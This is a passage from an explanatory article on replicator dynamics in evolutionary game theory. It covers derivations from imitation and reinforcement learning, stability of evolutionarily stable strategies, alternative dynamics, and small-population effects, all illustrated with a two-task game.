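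The two-task game shows the same bias in a milder form. An A-doer earns 5 if its partner did B and 1 if its partner did A, while a B-doer earns 3 or 2. An A-doer therefore earns more than a B-doer only when its own partner did B. Under "copy whoever did better", A spreads when B-doers are in the majority and declines when they are in the minority, so the population settles at half A and half B, even though A then earns 3 on average and B only 2.5. Under proportional imitation, the size of the payoff differences also matters, so the population moves on to three fifths A.

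Schlag found a second rule with the same expected effect that does not require agents to see what others earn. An agent becomes dissatisfied with a probability proportional to the gap between its own payoff and the maximum, and then copies whomever it meets. However, *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows that imitation dynamics do not produce the replicator equation, even in an infinite population, when the copying probability is a nonlinear function of the payoff gap. One such nonlinear rule is the widely used Fermi rule, in which a "temperature" sets how strongly payoffs affect the decision to switch.

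Schlag's result holds over a fixed number of rounds. If the population is large enough, the actual shares stay arbitrarily close to the predicted ones with probability arbitrarily close to one. Because the predicted path moves in rounds, the continuous equation needs a further limit, in which only a small part of the population switches at a time. *Agent Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a guide to simulating such models, likewise recommends the approximation when the population is large and agents seldom revise their strategies. The fixed number of rounds matters because chance can wipe out a strategy in any finite population, and the strategy cannot return if agents only copy one another.

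### From reinforcement learning

The third derivation replaces the population with a single agent that learns by trial and error. The share *x*ᵢ becomes the probability that the agent chooses action *i*, and the payoff becomes its reward. Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, began with a mathematical model of learning that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had developed in the 1950s. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, give the proof for a simple version called Cross learning. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that chooses action *j* and receives reward *r* makes two adjustments, where *δ* is the step size:

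- the probability of *j* rises by *δr*(1 − *x*ⱼ),
- the probability of every other action *i* falls by *δrx*ᵢ.

Dividing the payoffs of the two-task game by 5 puts them on the required scale. Take an agent that is equally likely to do either task and has a step size of 0.01. If it does A while its partner does B, its reward is 1 and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.505. If both do B, the reward is 0.4 and the probability of B rises to 0.502. Any rewarded action becomes more likely after the agent takes it, so the overall direction of change depends on which action gains more on average.

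The agent chooses *i* with probability *x*ᵢ and then raises it by *δf*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ) on average. With probability *x*ⱼ it chooses some other action *j* and lowers *x*ᵢ by *δf*ⱼ*x*ᵢ. The expected change in *x*ᵢ is therefore

*δx*ᵢ[*f*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ) − Σ *x*ⱼ*f*ⱼ] = *δx*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *φ*),

where the sum runs over all actions other than *i*.

A single learner does not follow this average at every step, but if the steps are small, it collects many rewards before its probabilities change much, so good and bad luck even out. Borgers and Sarin proved that the learning process converges to replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit, as the step size shrinks to zero. When Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in three standard games, the paths closely followed the equation. Large steps can produce very different behaviour. For example, with a step size of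 1, a single reward of 1 makes the agent repeat the action it just took for ever.

In such a pair, each agent has its own probabilities and learns against the other's, so the model needs a replicator equation for each. The single-population equation applies to the pair only while both agents have the same probabilities. Two learners that start slightly different can diverge and take different tasks, which a single population cannot do.

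### What Q-learning adds

Cross learning adjusts probabilities directly. Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement learning methods, instead keeps an estimate *Q*ᵢ of each action's value and moves it a fraction *α* of the way towards each new reward. In the version researchers usually compare with replicator dynamics, the agent chooses action *i* with probability proportional to e^(*Q*ᵢ/*τ*), where the temperature *τ* controls exploration. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) explains that an agent with a temperature near zero nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, while one with a very high temperature chooses almost at random.

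*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) derives the resulting equation from this choice rule. Taking logarithms gives ln *x*ᵢ = *Q*ᵢ/*τ* − *C*, where *C* is the same for every action. An action's probability therefore grows when its estimate rises faster than the average estimate, with each action weighted by its probability. If every estimate moves towards its expected reward at rate *α*(*f*ᵢ − *Q*ᵢ), replacing *Q*ᵢ with *τ*(ln *x*ᵢ + *C*) yields

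d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = (*α*/*τ*)·*x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *φ*) − *αx*ᵢ(ln *x*ᵢ − Σ *x*ₖ ln *x*ₖ).

Bloembergen and colleagues credit this model to Tuyls and colleagues (2003). The first term is replicator dynamics, and the second is an exploration term that raises the probability of actions the agent seldom takes and lowers that of actions it takes often. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the first term to selection and the second to mutation. The probabilities settle at a quantal response equilibrium, in which actions with higher payoffs are more likely but worse ones still occur. This equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero.

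Two identical learners in the two-task game come to rest where 3 − 5*x* = *τ* ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). At a temperature of 0.1 they do A about 59.3 per cent of the time, at 1 about 55.5 per cent, and at 10 about 51 per cent. An observer who knew only the replicator equation would wrongly take the 51 per cent as evidence of different payoffs.

The formula also assumes that the agent updates all its estimates at once. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken, so estimates for rare actions lag behind and learning can depart from the predicted path. Kaisers and Tuyls corrected this in 2010 by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the action. Two independent proofs show that, in two-player, two-action games, this frequency-adjusted version converges near a Nash equilibrium if the temperature gradually falls. Other learning rules have similar links to the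 equation. Klos and colleagues studied a rule that adjusts the agent's actions according to regret, which is how much less the agent earned than it could have, and found that it follows replicator dynamics multiplied by a variable learning speed.

### Solving the two-task game

With two strategies, a single share *x* describes the whole population. The average payoff is *xf*_A + (1 − *x*)*f*_B, so *f*_A − *φ* = (1 − *x*)(*f*_A − *f*_B). In the two-task game A earns 5 − 4*x* and B earns 2 + *x*, and the replicator equation becomes

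d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3 − 5*x*).

The share of A stays constant only at 0, 0.6 and 1. A spreads when its share is below 0.6, because the last factor is positive, and declines above 0.6, where that factor is negative. The population therefore approaches 60 per cent A whenever it starts with at least some members doing each task.

Separating the variables gives an exact solution:

*x*²(1 − *x*)³/|3 − 5*x*|⁵ = *K*e^(6*t*),

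where the constant *K* depends on the starting share. If 1 per cent of the population does A at first, it takes about 2.4 units of time for the share to reach 50 per cent and another 1.9 to reach 59 per cent. Near the end, the remaining distance halves every 0.58 units. The share never quite arrives at 60 per cent, although in a real population random fluctuations would soon be larger than the gap.

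The factor *x*(1 − *x*) explains the slow start. When almost nobody does A, there are few A-doers to reproduce or to copy, so a higher payoff does not by itself make A spread quickly.

### The possible outcomes for two strategies

The same method works for any two strategies. Let the payoffs be *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, and let *x* be the share using the first strategy. Then

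d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[(*b* − *d*)(1 − *x*) − (*c* − *a*)*x*].

The signs of *b* − *d* and *c* − *a* decide where the population goes:

| Payoffs | Outcome from an interior start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *c* > *a* and *b* > *d* | Both strategies persist, with the first at (*b* − *d*)/(*b* − *d* + *c* − *a*) | The two-task game |
| *a* > *c* and *b* > *d* | The first takes over | Hawk–Dove when the prize is worth more than an injury costs |
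| *c* > *a* and *d* > *b* | The second takes over | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| *a* > *c* and *d* > *b* | Either can take over, depending on the start | Choosing left or right |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other agent does, so defection takes over the population. Everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated, because two cooperators earn more than two defectors.

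The last row has two stable states. In the left–right game of the previous section, everyone ends up going right if more than a third do so at the start, and left if fewer do. The starting states that lead to a stable state form its basin of attraction. The basin for going right is therefore twice as large as the basin for going left.

If one of the two comparisons is a tie, the other determines the direction. If both are ties, the shares do not change. Cycles cannot occur with only two strategies, because the state moves along a line and would have to pass through the same share in both directions.

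### Three strategies and a lizard

With three strategies, the population can cycle. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Too much rock favours paper, more paper favours scissors, and more scissors favours rock again. The average payoff is always 0 and the three strategies' payoffs add up to 0, so the growth rates of their shares also add up to 0 and the product of the shares never changes. A population that starts away from the equal mixture therefore circles it for ever, without spiralling inward or outward.

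If the payoff for a tie changes to *t*, the growth rate of the product becomes *t*(1 − 3*S*), where *S* is the sum of the squared shares. *S* is greater than 1/3 except at the equal mixture, so the product rises and the population spirals inwards when *t* is negative. The population spirals outwards when *t* is between 0 and 1, the case in which the game has no ESS. Rock, paper and scissors then each make up nearly the whole population in turn, and each period lasts longer than the one before.

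The best-known field case is the side-blotched lizard of the western United States. *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (Sinervo and Lively, 1996) described three kinds of male with different throat colours. Orange males take large territories from blue ones but cannot watch over all the females there. Yellow males, which look and behave like females, sneak matings in those territories. Blue males guard their mates closely, so they do better against yellow males. Each colour can thus spread when the colour it beats is common, and the three frequencies rise and fall in turn.

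Barry Sinervo collected the data by marking lizards in the hills outside Merced, California, and recapturing the survivors, as The New York Times (2026) recounts. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* later re-examined the game with a continuous record of the colours from 1990 to 2013 and data from three experimental populations. It used a broader measure of fitness than earlier work, which had focused on how many young each male sired, and found the same cyclic order. This is good evidence that success depends on which colours are common, but many equations besides the replicator equation would produce a cycle from that order.

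The genetics differ from the model, too. Biologists had thought that three versions of one gene produced the three colours. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two versions, in the DNA that regulates a gene called sepiapterin reductase. One is associated with orange males and the other with blue ones. Yellow males appear to have the same genetic background as blue males and to become yellow as they develop. A blue male's sons may therefore be yellow, whereas Taylor and Jonker assumed that offspring use their parent's strategy. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, this arrangement preserved the variety of colours better than three gene versions would.

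### Absent and dominated strategies

Because the equation multiplies a strategy's payoff advantage by its current share, a strategy that starts at zero stays at zero. If everyone in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates, they will keep cooperating, even though a single defector would start a takeover. Imitators cannot copy what nobody does, and a Cross learner never tries an action that it gives zero probability. The equation also never removes a strategy completely in a finite time.

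Modellers can add the missing variation. *Replicator Dynamics*, a textbook chapter, gives a version in which some offspring differ from their parents, so selection and mutation operate together. Exploration plays a similar role in Q-learning by keeping some chance of choosing every action. Some alternative dynamics let agents adopt an unused strategy because they can work out that it would benefit them.

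A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, earns more against every possible opponent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Akin proved in 1980 that the replicator equation eliminates all such strategies in the long run if every strategy is present at the start.

The proof is short when one pure strategy dominates another. The ratio of the better strategy's share to the worse one's grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. If that difference is always at least some positive amount *m*, the ratio grows at least as fast as e^(*mt*), so the worse strategy's share shrinks to zero.

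A task can also die out when only a mixture of other tasks dominates it. For example, we can add to the two-task game a safe task C that earns 2.5 whatever the partner does, and let A and B each earn 3 when the partner does C. Neither A nor B always beats C, because A earns only 1 against an A-doer and B earns only 2 against a B-doer. But an agent that does A one fifth of the time and B the rest earns 2.6 against either of them, and 3 against a C-doer. The quantity (1/5) ln *x*_A + (4/5) ln *x*_B − ln *x*_C therefore rises by at least 0.1 per unit of time. The first two terms can never be positive, so *x*_C must eventually fall towards zero, even though no individual in the population plays the mixture that dominates C.

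Weakly dominated strategies can survive. Such a strategy never does better than its rival and does worse against at least one opponent. If that opponent is dying out, the disadvantage may fade before it eliminates the dominated strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Brian Skyrms found games in which replicator dynamics nearly always ends with a weakly dominated strategy still in use.

### Growth that does not come from the game

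The most serious recent objection to the equation concerns its first derivation. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, argue that biologists apply it to organisms that would reproduce at different rates even if they never met. They start from the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard ecological model of interacting populations. With two types, the number of type 1 grows at rate *r*₁ + *a*₁₁*n*₁ + *a*₁₂*n*₂. Here *r*₁ is the type's intrinsic growth rate, which applies when it is rare and has no interactions, and the other terms are the effects of meeting each type. Converting numbers into shares gives

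d*x*₁/d*t* = *Nx*₁*x*₂[(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*N* + *f*₁ − *f*₂],

where *N* is the total population. If the two intrinsic rates are equal, the first term in the brackets vanishes and what remains is the replicator equation, apart from its speed. The term also vanishes if the population grows without limit. In a bounded population with unequal rates, however, the shares depend on *N*, which changes over time as well. No replicator equation then describes the shares by themselves.

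The difference can reverse a standard prediction. In one of their examples, meeting a cooperator changes a cooperator's growth rate by −3 and a defector's by +1, while meeting a defector changes a cooperator's by −5 and a defector's by −4. Defectors do better against either type, but a population of cooperators would do better than one of defectors, so these are the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. With equal intrinsic rates, cooperators die out. But if defectors have an intrinsic rate of 1, cooperators survive alongside them when the cooperators' intrinsic rate exceeds 1.25. When it is 2, cooperators make up three eighths of the stable population.

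Tarnita and Traulsen think something similar happened in research on yeast. Some yeast cells make an enzyme, invertase, that turns sucrose into glucose, and 99 per cent of the benefit goes to neighbouring cells. Researchers described the producers as cooperators and expected non-producers to displace them, but in the laboratory the two coexisted. An important reason is that producers keep the remaining 1 per cent, which gives them a considerable growth advantage when they are rare and sucrose is the only food. Their coexistence looked like a puzzle about cooperation only because the model had left out this advantage.

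Part of the difficulty disappears if the payoff includes everything that affects growth, as it did for Taylor and Jonker. When the effects of encounters depend only on the shares, one can add each type's intrinsic growth rate to all the payoffs in its row, and the replicator equation works with these corrected payoffs. Suppose that A-doers in the two-task game grew faster by 1 regardless of whom they met. The equation would become d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(4 − 5*x*), and A's stable share would be 80 per cent instead of 60. This correction is not enough when crowding limits the population and the effects of encounters depend on absolute numbers, as in the yeast example. A biologist then has to model the numbers as well as the shares.

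The objection is much weaker against the other two derivations, because a strategy can spread by imitation or learning without anyone reproducing. Tarnita and Traulsen make an exception for human social behaviour, where they accept that replicator dynamics may be as suitable as any alternative. Even there, the payoff has to include any reward from outside the game, such as a fixed bonus for doing task A. Schlag's derivation also requires that any two agents be equally likely to observe each other. If agents doing A are easier to notice than agents doing B, A can spread beyond 60 per cent because of a difference that the payoff table does not include.

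## When evolutionary stability means return to equilibrium

An ESS earns more than rare mutants when we compare payoffs at a single moment. Whether a disturbed population returns to its old state depends on how the strategies' shares of the population change over time, so we need a proof to connect evolutionary stability with return to equilibrium.

### Rest points and Nash equilibria

A rest point is a population state at which no share changes. Under the replicator equation, this means that all strategies in use earn the same. A rest point is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, list four results that researchers sometimes call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

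- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
- If a population starts with every strategy present and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The last two results have the same proof. If a state is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy would earn more than the average there and in every state close by. Once that strategy is present, its share grows at no less than some fixed rate while the population stays close, so the population must eventually leave.

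The converse of each of the four results is false. In the two-task game, a population that does only A is at rest because there are no B-doers to copy, but it is not at a Nash equilibrium. The Hawk–Dove mixture is asymptotically stable but not strict. The earlier game in which agents earn 2 each if both choose *S*₁ and 1 each otherwise is a counterexample to the other two converses. Everyone choosing *S*₂ is a Nash equilibrium, but once the share *x* of *S*₁ is above zero, it grows at the rate *x*²(1 − *x*), so the population moves away from that equilibrium, slowly at first, and never returns.

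### Why a population returns to an ESS

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction as the population moves. If it only rises, and is highest at one particular state, the population has to climb towards that state. For an ESS that uses the strategies in proportions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the function is

*V* = *x*₁^*p*₁ · *x*₂^*p*₂ · …

The argument has three steps:

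1. *V* is highest at *p*. The difference between ln *V* at *x* and at *p* is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*x*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), summed over the strategies that *p* uses. Since ln *y* is at most *y* − 1, this is at most Σ(*x*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ), which cannot be positive. It is zero only if *x* = *p*.
2. Each share *x*ᵢ grows at rate *f*ᵢ − *φ*, so *V* grows at rate Σ *p*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *φ*). This equals *u*(*p*, *x*) − *u*(*x*, *x*).
3. An ESS is locally superior, which means that *u*(*p*, *x*) is greater than *u*(*x*, *x*) for every other *x* close to *p*. *V* therefore rises everywhere near *p* except at *p* itself.

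The states at which *V* is only slightly below its maximum make up a small region around *p*. A population inside this region cannot leave it, because *V* would have to fall. The population also cannot stop before it reaches *p*. Every ESS is therefore asymptotically stable.

In the two-task game, *V* = *x*^0.6 · (1 − *x*)^0.4 and its growth rate is 5(*x* − 0.6)², which contains the same squared term as the residents' advantage over mutants. If the share of A-doers starts at 1 per cent, *V* rises from 0.063 towards its maximum of 0.510.

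Taylor and Jonker gave the first proof in 1978, for regular ESSs, against which every unused strategy earns strictly less. Hofbauer and colleagues removed this restriction a year later by introducing the product *V*. If an ESS uses every strategy, the inequality in the third step holds for all states, so the population returns to equilibrium after any disturbance that does not wipe out a strategy. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* extends the theorem to games in which more than two agents play at once, so the theorem also applies to teams whose members all work together.

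In a common-payoff game, the converse is also true. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that a state in such a game is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable, and exactly when the average payoff has a strict local maximum there. The average payoff never falls as the population evolves, but the population may settle at a local maximum that is not the highest. In the left–right game, for example, it can settle on going left.

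### A stable state that is not an ESS

In other games, a population can return reliably to a state that is not an ESS. Taylor and Jonker showed this with the following payoffs, where *a* is a number we can vary:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Strategy 2** | 5 | *a* | 0 |
| **Strategy 3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

When *a* is below 4, the game resembles rock-paper-scissors, in that strategy 2 does best against 1, 3 against 2, and 1 against 3. If *a* lies between −8 and 8.5, all three strategies earn the same when their shares are (17 − 2*a*, 11, 8 + *a*)/(36 − *a*).

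To test whether this state is an ESS, suppose that a share *ε* of the population switches to different proportions, with *s* more of strategy 1 and *t* more of strategy 2. The group's average payoff then exceeds that of the other agents by

*ε*[*at*² − (*s* − *t*)²].

If *a* is negative, every such group does worse than the rest. If *a* is positive, a group with *s* = *t* does better, and if *a* is zero, that group does equally well. The state is therefore an ESS only if *a* is negative.

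The condition for dynamic stability is weaker. When *a* is between 1 and 3, a slightly disturbed population circles the equilibrium, and its distance from that point changes at an average rate of 9(*a* − 3)/(72 − 2*a*). This rate is negative when *a* is below 3, so between 0 and 3 the population returns to a state that is not an ESS.

When *a* = 1, the equilibrium is (15, 11, 9)/35. If a tenth of the population switches to the proportions (18, 17, 0)/35, that group earns an average of 2.438 and the rest earn 2.436. The group's advantage doesn't last, because its two strategies earn different payoffs. Strategy 1 now earns 2.363, while strategy 2 earns 2.517 and strategy 3 earns 2.457. Strategy 2 therefore spreads and strategy 1 declines, which destroys the 18:17 ratio that gave the group its advantage. The increase in strategy 2 then favours strategy 3, whose increase in turn favours strategy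 1, so the population spirals around the equilibrium. For small disturbances, each circuit takes about 5.9 units of time and reduces the distance from equilibrium to about 22 per cent of what it was.

Taylor and Jonker pointed out that the group could keep its advantage only if its members using strategy 2 gave some of their payoff to those using strategy 1, so that the ratio stayed at 18:17. An ESS is safe even from groups that share payoffs this way, but a state that is only asymptotically stable may not be. This difference matters if agents can pool their rewards.

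They also thought that when *a* was slightly above 3, the population would settle into a stable cycle. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a 1981 theorem that rules this out, because it shows that the replicator equation with three strategies has no isolated cycles. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes another three-strategy game in which a state can be stable without being an ESS, in this case when a parameter lies between 3.5 and 6.5. The two kinds of stability coincide when there are only two strategies, as in the two-task game.

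### If individuals can randomise

So far each agent has used one pure strategy. Suppose instead that each agent plays a random mixture of the three strategies and that its offspring inherit the whole mixture. Let *a* = 1, and let residents play the strategies in the proportions (15, 11, 9)/35 and mutants in the proportions (18, 17, 0)/35. Selection can no longer change how often mutants use strategy 1 relative to strategy 2. Mutants earn about 0.022*ε* more than residents at every share *ε*, so they spread until they take over or another type arrives. They would take about 4,650 units of time to rise from 1 per cent to half the population.

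If individuals can randomise, the ESS is therefore the right test of stability. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the exact result, which Ross Cressman proved in the 1990s. A strategy *p* is an ESS if and only if, for every collection of pure or mixed types that can produce *p* as its average, the population's average behaviour returns to *p* after a small disturbance. In the two-task game, the share of A therefore returns to 60 per cent whether the agents are specialists, randomisers or some of each.

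### Generations that overshoot

The stability theorem assumes continuous change. Taylor and Jonker found that it fails for separate generations, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie has a small negative payoff. If a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie −0.1, the equal mixture is an ESS because ties are penalised, and under the continuous equation the distance from it shrinks by about 3 per cent per unit of time.

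If the payoff is the number of individuals added per parent in each generation, a loser dies without offspring and a winner leaves two individuals. The distance from the equal mixture then grows by about 14 per cent per generation. The continuous path is almost a circle, but each generation moves the population in a straight line along the tangent, so it ends up slightly outside the circle. The pull towards the centre is too weak to offset this. Taylor and Jonker showed that increasing the penalty for ties never gives the equilibrium the usual guarantee of stability in this model.

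Smaller changes from one generation to the next solve the problem. Hofbauer and Sigmund's discrete equation includes a background payoff, which represents offspring that do not depend on the game. Raising this payoff makes the changes smaller because the contests matter less in each generation. It is 1 in the example, and any value above 5.05 would return the population to the equal mixture.

In the two-task game this reproduction rule never jumps past 60 per cent, but other rules can. One common rule multiplies each task's share by e raised to the power of its payoff, then rescales the shares to sum to one. With the payoffs in the table, it converges. If we double all the payoffs and start at 50 per cent A, the share goes to 73, 42, 81 and 34 per cent, moving further from 60 each time. A team of five or ten can overshoot even more. If all members switch at once to whichever task would have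 had the higher payoff, they alternate between everyone doing A and everyone doing B. Letting one member revise at a time avoids this.

### Agents that consider unused strategies

Two alternatives to replicator dynamics let agents evaluate any strategy directly, including one that nobody uses. Under the Brown–Nash–von Neumann (BNN) dynamics, agents switch to strategies that earn more than the population average. Under the Smith dynamics, they switch to strategies that earn more than their own. Writing [*z*]₊ for *z* when it is positive and for zero otherwise, the equations are

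- BNN: d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = [*f*ᵢ − *φ*]₊ − *x*ᵢ Σ [*f*ⱼ − *φ*]₊,
- Smith: d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σ *x*ⱼ[*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ]₊ − *x*ᵢ Σ [*f*ⱼ − *f*ᵢ]₊.

In both, the first term represents agents who adopt strategy *i* and the second represents those who abandon it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the BNN rule because the population average is often a payoff that no available strategy would earn.

While A is the better task in the two-task game, its share grows as follows:

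| Dynamics | Growth of A's share | With 1 per cent doing A |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | *x*(1 − *x*)(3 − 5*x*) | 0.03 |
| BNN | (1 − *x*)²(3 − 5*x*) | 2.89 |
| Smith | (1 − *x*)(3 − 5*x*) | 2.92 |

All three dynamics lead to 60 per cent A, but only the replicator equation has the factor *x* that makes a rare task spread slowly. A's share rises from 1 to 50 per cent in 0.55 units of time under the Smith dynamics, compared with 2.4 under the replicator equation. Under the Smith dynamics it would even grow from zero, because agents can see that A would have a higher payoff even when nobody does it.

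*Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) proved that every regular ESS is asymptotically stable under the BNN and Smith dynamics, and also when agents always switch to the best available strategy. Cressman had already shown the same for a broad class of imitation rules. We can therefore predict that a population slightly disturbed from a regular ESS will return to it, without knowing exactly how its members revise their choices. This result is local, however. No reasonable adjustment rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, because in some games the population cycles under all such rules.

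Cycling also allows strictly dominated strategies to survive, although the replicator equation eliminates them. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, built an example in three steps:

1. They started with rock-paper-scissors in which a loss costs more than a win earns. Under both the BNN and Smith dynamics, the population cycles for ever.
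2. They added an exact copy of scissors. The two versions attract new users equally fast however many users each already has, while the more common version loses more users. Their shares therefore become equal, and at some points in the cycle each exceeds one sixth of the population.
3. They lowered all of the copy's payoffs by the same small amount. The copy now always earns less than scissors, but the cycle changes only slightly and the copy's share still exceeds one sixth again and again.

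The copy survives because agents keep adopting it whenever it beats the average or their current strategy, even though scissors would do better. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that the same can happen under any dynamics that meet four mild conditions, including that agents take up an unused strategy when it is a best reply. The copy can therefore survive even when agents mostly imitate each other, as long as they sometimes evaluate strategies directly.

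Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) showed in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that dominated strategies can also survive under imitation if the way agents copy favours rare or common strategies. In all these cases, dominated strategies survive only if the strategy shares keep changing. If the shares settle, so do the payoffs, and even simple rules then lead agents away from a dominated strategy. A team whose members keep changing tasks may therefore keep using a method that is always worse than another.

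All these dynamics use expected payoffs. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, considered agents who weight each payoff by the logarithm of the probability of the other agent's action instead of by the probability. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a strategy with higher payoffs gets a lower score, and a strictly dominant strategy dies out. Complementary games keep their general pattern, but the equilibrium moves. In the two-task game, it would move from 60 per cent A to about 43.

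### Populations of five or ten

A team of five can change its share of A-doers only in steps of 20 percentage points. Suppose each member works equally often with each of the others. With three members on A and two on B, the A-doers' average payoff is 3 and the B-doers' is 2.75. Nobody gains by switching alone, because an A-doer's payoff would fall to 2.5 and a B-doer's to 2. In a team of ten, six on A and four on B is the only division from which nobody gains by switching alone.

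A team of three A-doers and two B-doers may not keep that split if its members copy each other. The B-doers see that A-doers earn more, but if one of them switches, all four A-doers earn only 2 and the remaining B-doer earns 3. Hofbauer and Sigmund warn of this effect in finite populations, where a better strategy may stop being better as soon as one more agent adopts it. If both B-doers switch at once, everyone does A, and copying can't bring B back.

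Randomising does not produce a reliable division either. If each member does A with probability 3/5, a team of five has exactly three members doing A only 35 per cent of the time, and all five do the same task 9 per cent of the time. A team of ten has exactly six members doing A 25 per cent of the time.

A mutant in a small population also has a noticeable effect on the residents' payoffs. Mark Schaffer's version of the ESS, from 1988, takes this into account. It compares the mutants' payoff with what residents earn when some of their partners are mutants. In the two-task game, the stable probability of doing A among *N* agents is

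(3*N* − 4)/(5*N* − 10).

This probability of doing A is 73 per cent for five agents and 65 per cent for ten, and it approaches 60 per cent as *N* grows. A lone mutant earns the same as the residents, and two or more identical mutants earn less than the residents. The probability is higher in small groups because doing A harms an agent's partners, and selection favours an agent that earns more than its rivals, even when this lowers its own earnings. The correction therefore applies to agents who copy or replace one another according to relative success, but agents who learn only from their own rewards have no reason to do A more than 60 per cent of the time.

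Chance also matters more in small populations. Nowak and colleagues (2004) calculated the probability that a single mutant's descendants take over the population. In their model, one individual at a time produces a copy of itself, which replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. A higher payoff makes reproduction slightly more likely. If payoffs had no effect, a mutant would take over a population of *N* individuals with probability 1/*N*, which is 20 per cent in a team of five and 10 per cent in a team of ten. Small groups whose members copy each other can therefore adopt a change by chance, even if it brings no benefit.

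Weak selection raises the mutant's chances of taking over above 1/*N* if the sum of (*N* − *i*)·*d*ᵢ is positive, where *d*ᵢ is the mutants' payoff advantage when there are *i* of them and *i* runs from 1 to *N* − 1. Small numbers of mutants carry more weight because every takeover starts with them. With these weights, the mutants' average share in a large population is one third. Since the payoff advantage changes linearly with the share, its sign at one third determines the sign of the sum. Weak selection therefore favours a takeover if the mutant strategy earns more than the resident one when a third of the population uses it, a result known as the one-third law.

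In the left–right game, going right becomes the better choice once more than a third of the population does it, so weak selection neither raises nor lowers the chance that a single right-goer takes over. If going right together had a payoff of 3 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to a quarter and selection would favour the takeover, even though going left is an ESS. Nowak and colleagues therefore added the requirement that, in a finite population, selection must also make a single mutant's chance of taking over less than 1/*N*.

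The law is an approximation for large populations, and it can fail with five agents. In the two-task game, it predicts that selection favours a single B-doer taking over a population of A-doers. With ten agents the full sum gives the same answer, though only just. With five agents the sum is negative, so the B-doer's chance of taking over is below 20 per cent.

### Rare mistakes and the long run

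If agents occasionally make mistakes, a population can leave even a stable state. Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied this in 1990 by adding random noise to the replicator equation. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob modelled a finite population whose members adopt the more successful strategy but sometimes choose at random. In the long run, such a population spends a fixed proportion of its time in each state. When mistakes are rare enough, it spends almost all its time in a small set of states, often a single equilibrium. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, in two-strategy coordination games most models select the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game is the one with the larger basin of attraction.

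We can see why by counting mistakes in the left–right game. Suppose that in each period all members go the way that would have paid better given the whole team's last choices, but each one errs with probability 1 per cent. Since the threshold for going right is a third, fewer mistakes lead from left to right than back again:

| Team | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents | 2 mistakes, about once in 1,000 periods | 4 mistakes, about once in 20 million |
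| Ten agents | 4 mistakes, about once in 500,000 periods | 7 mistakes, about once in 860 billion |

Both teams go right nearly all the time in the long run, but only the team of five is likely to get there soon. For the team of ten, the starting point may matter more than the long-run prediction.

The risk-dominant equilibrium can pay less than another equilibrium. If a risky option pays 4 when both agents choose it and 0 when only one does, while a safe option always pays 3, the risky option pays more on average only when more than three quarters of the team choose it. A team of five then needs four mistakes to move from safe to risky and only two to move back, so its agents end up earning 3 instead of 4. In games with more strategies, the predicted equilibrium can also depend on whether agents imitate or work out a best reply.

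The two-task game has only one stable share of A-doers, so rare mistakes do not permanently change how many agents do each task, but they can change which agents do it. Suppose members of the team of five revise one at a time, and an A-doer switches to B by mistake. All three B-doers would now gain by switching to A, and whichever revises first restores the division of three A-doers and two B-doers. If the order is random, the agent who made the mistake returns to its old task only one time in three. Repeated mistakes can therefore move the team among ten possible role assignments, or 210 in a team of ten, even though the share of A-doers recovers quickly each time.

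### Interacting only with neighbours

All the models so far assume that any two agents are equally likely to meet. Martin Nowak and Robert May instead placed agents on a square grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. In one common version of such models, agents then copy whichever neighbour earned the most. Defection is strictly dominant in all three of the examples that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, yet the outcomes differ:

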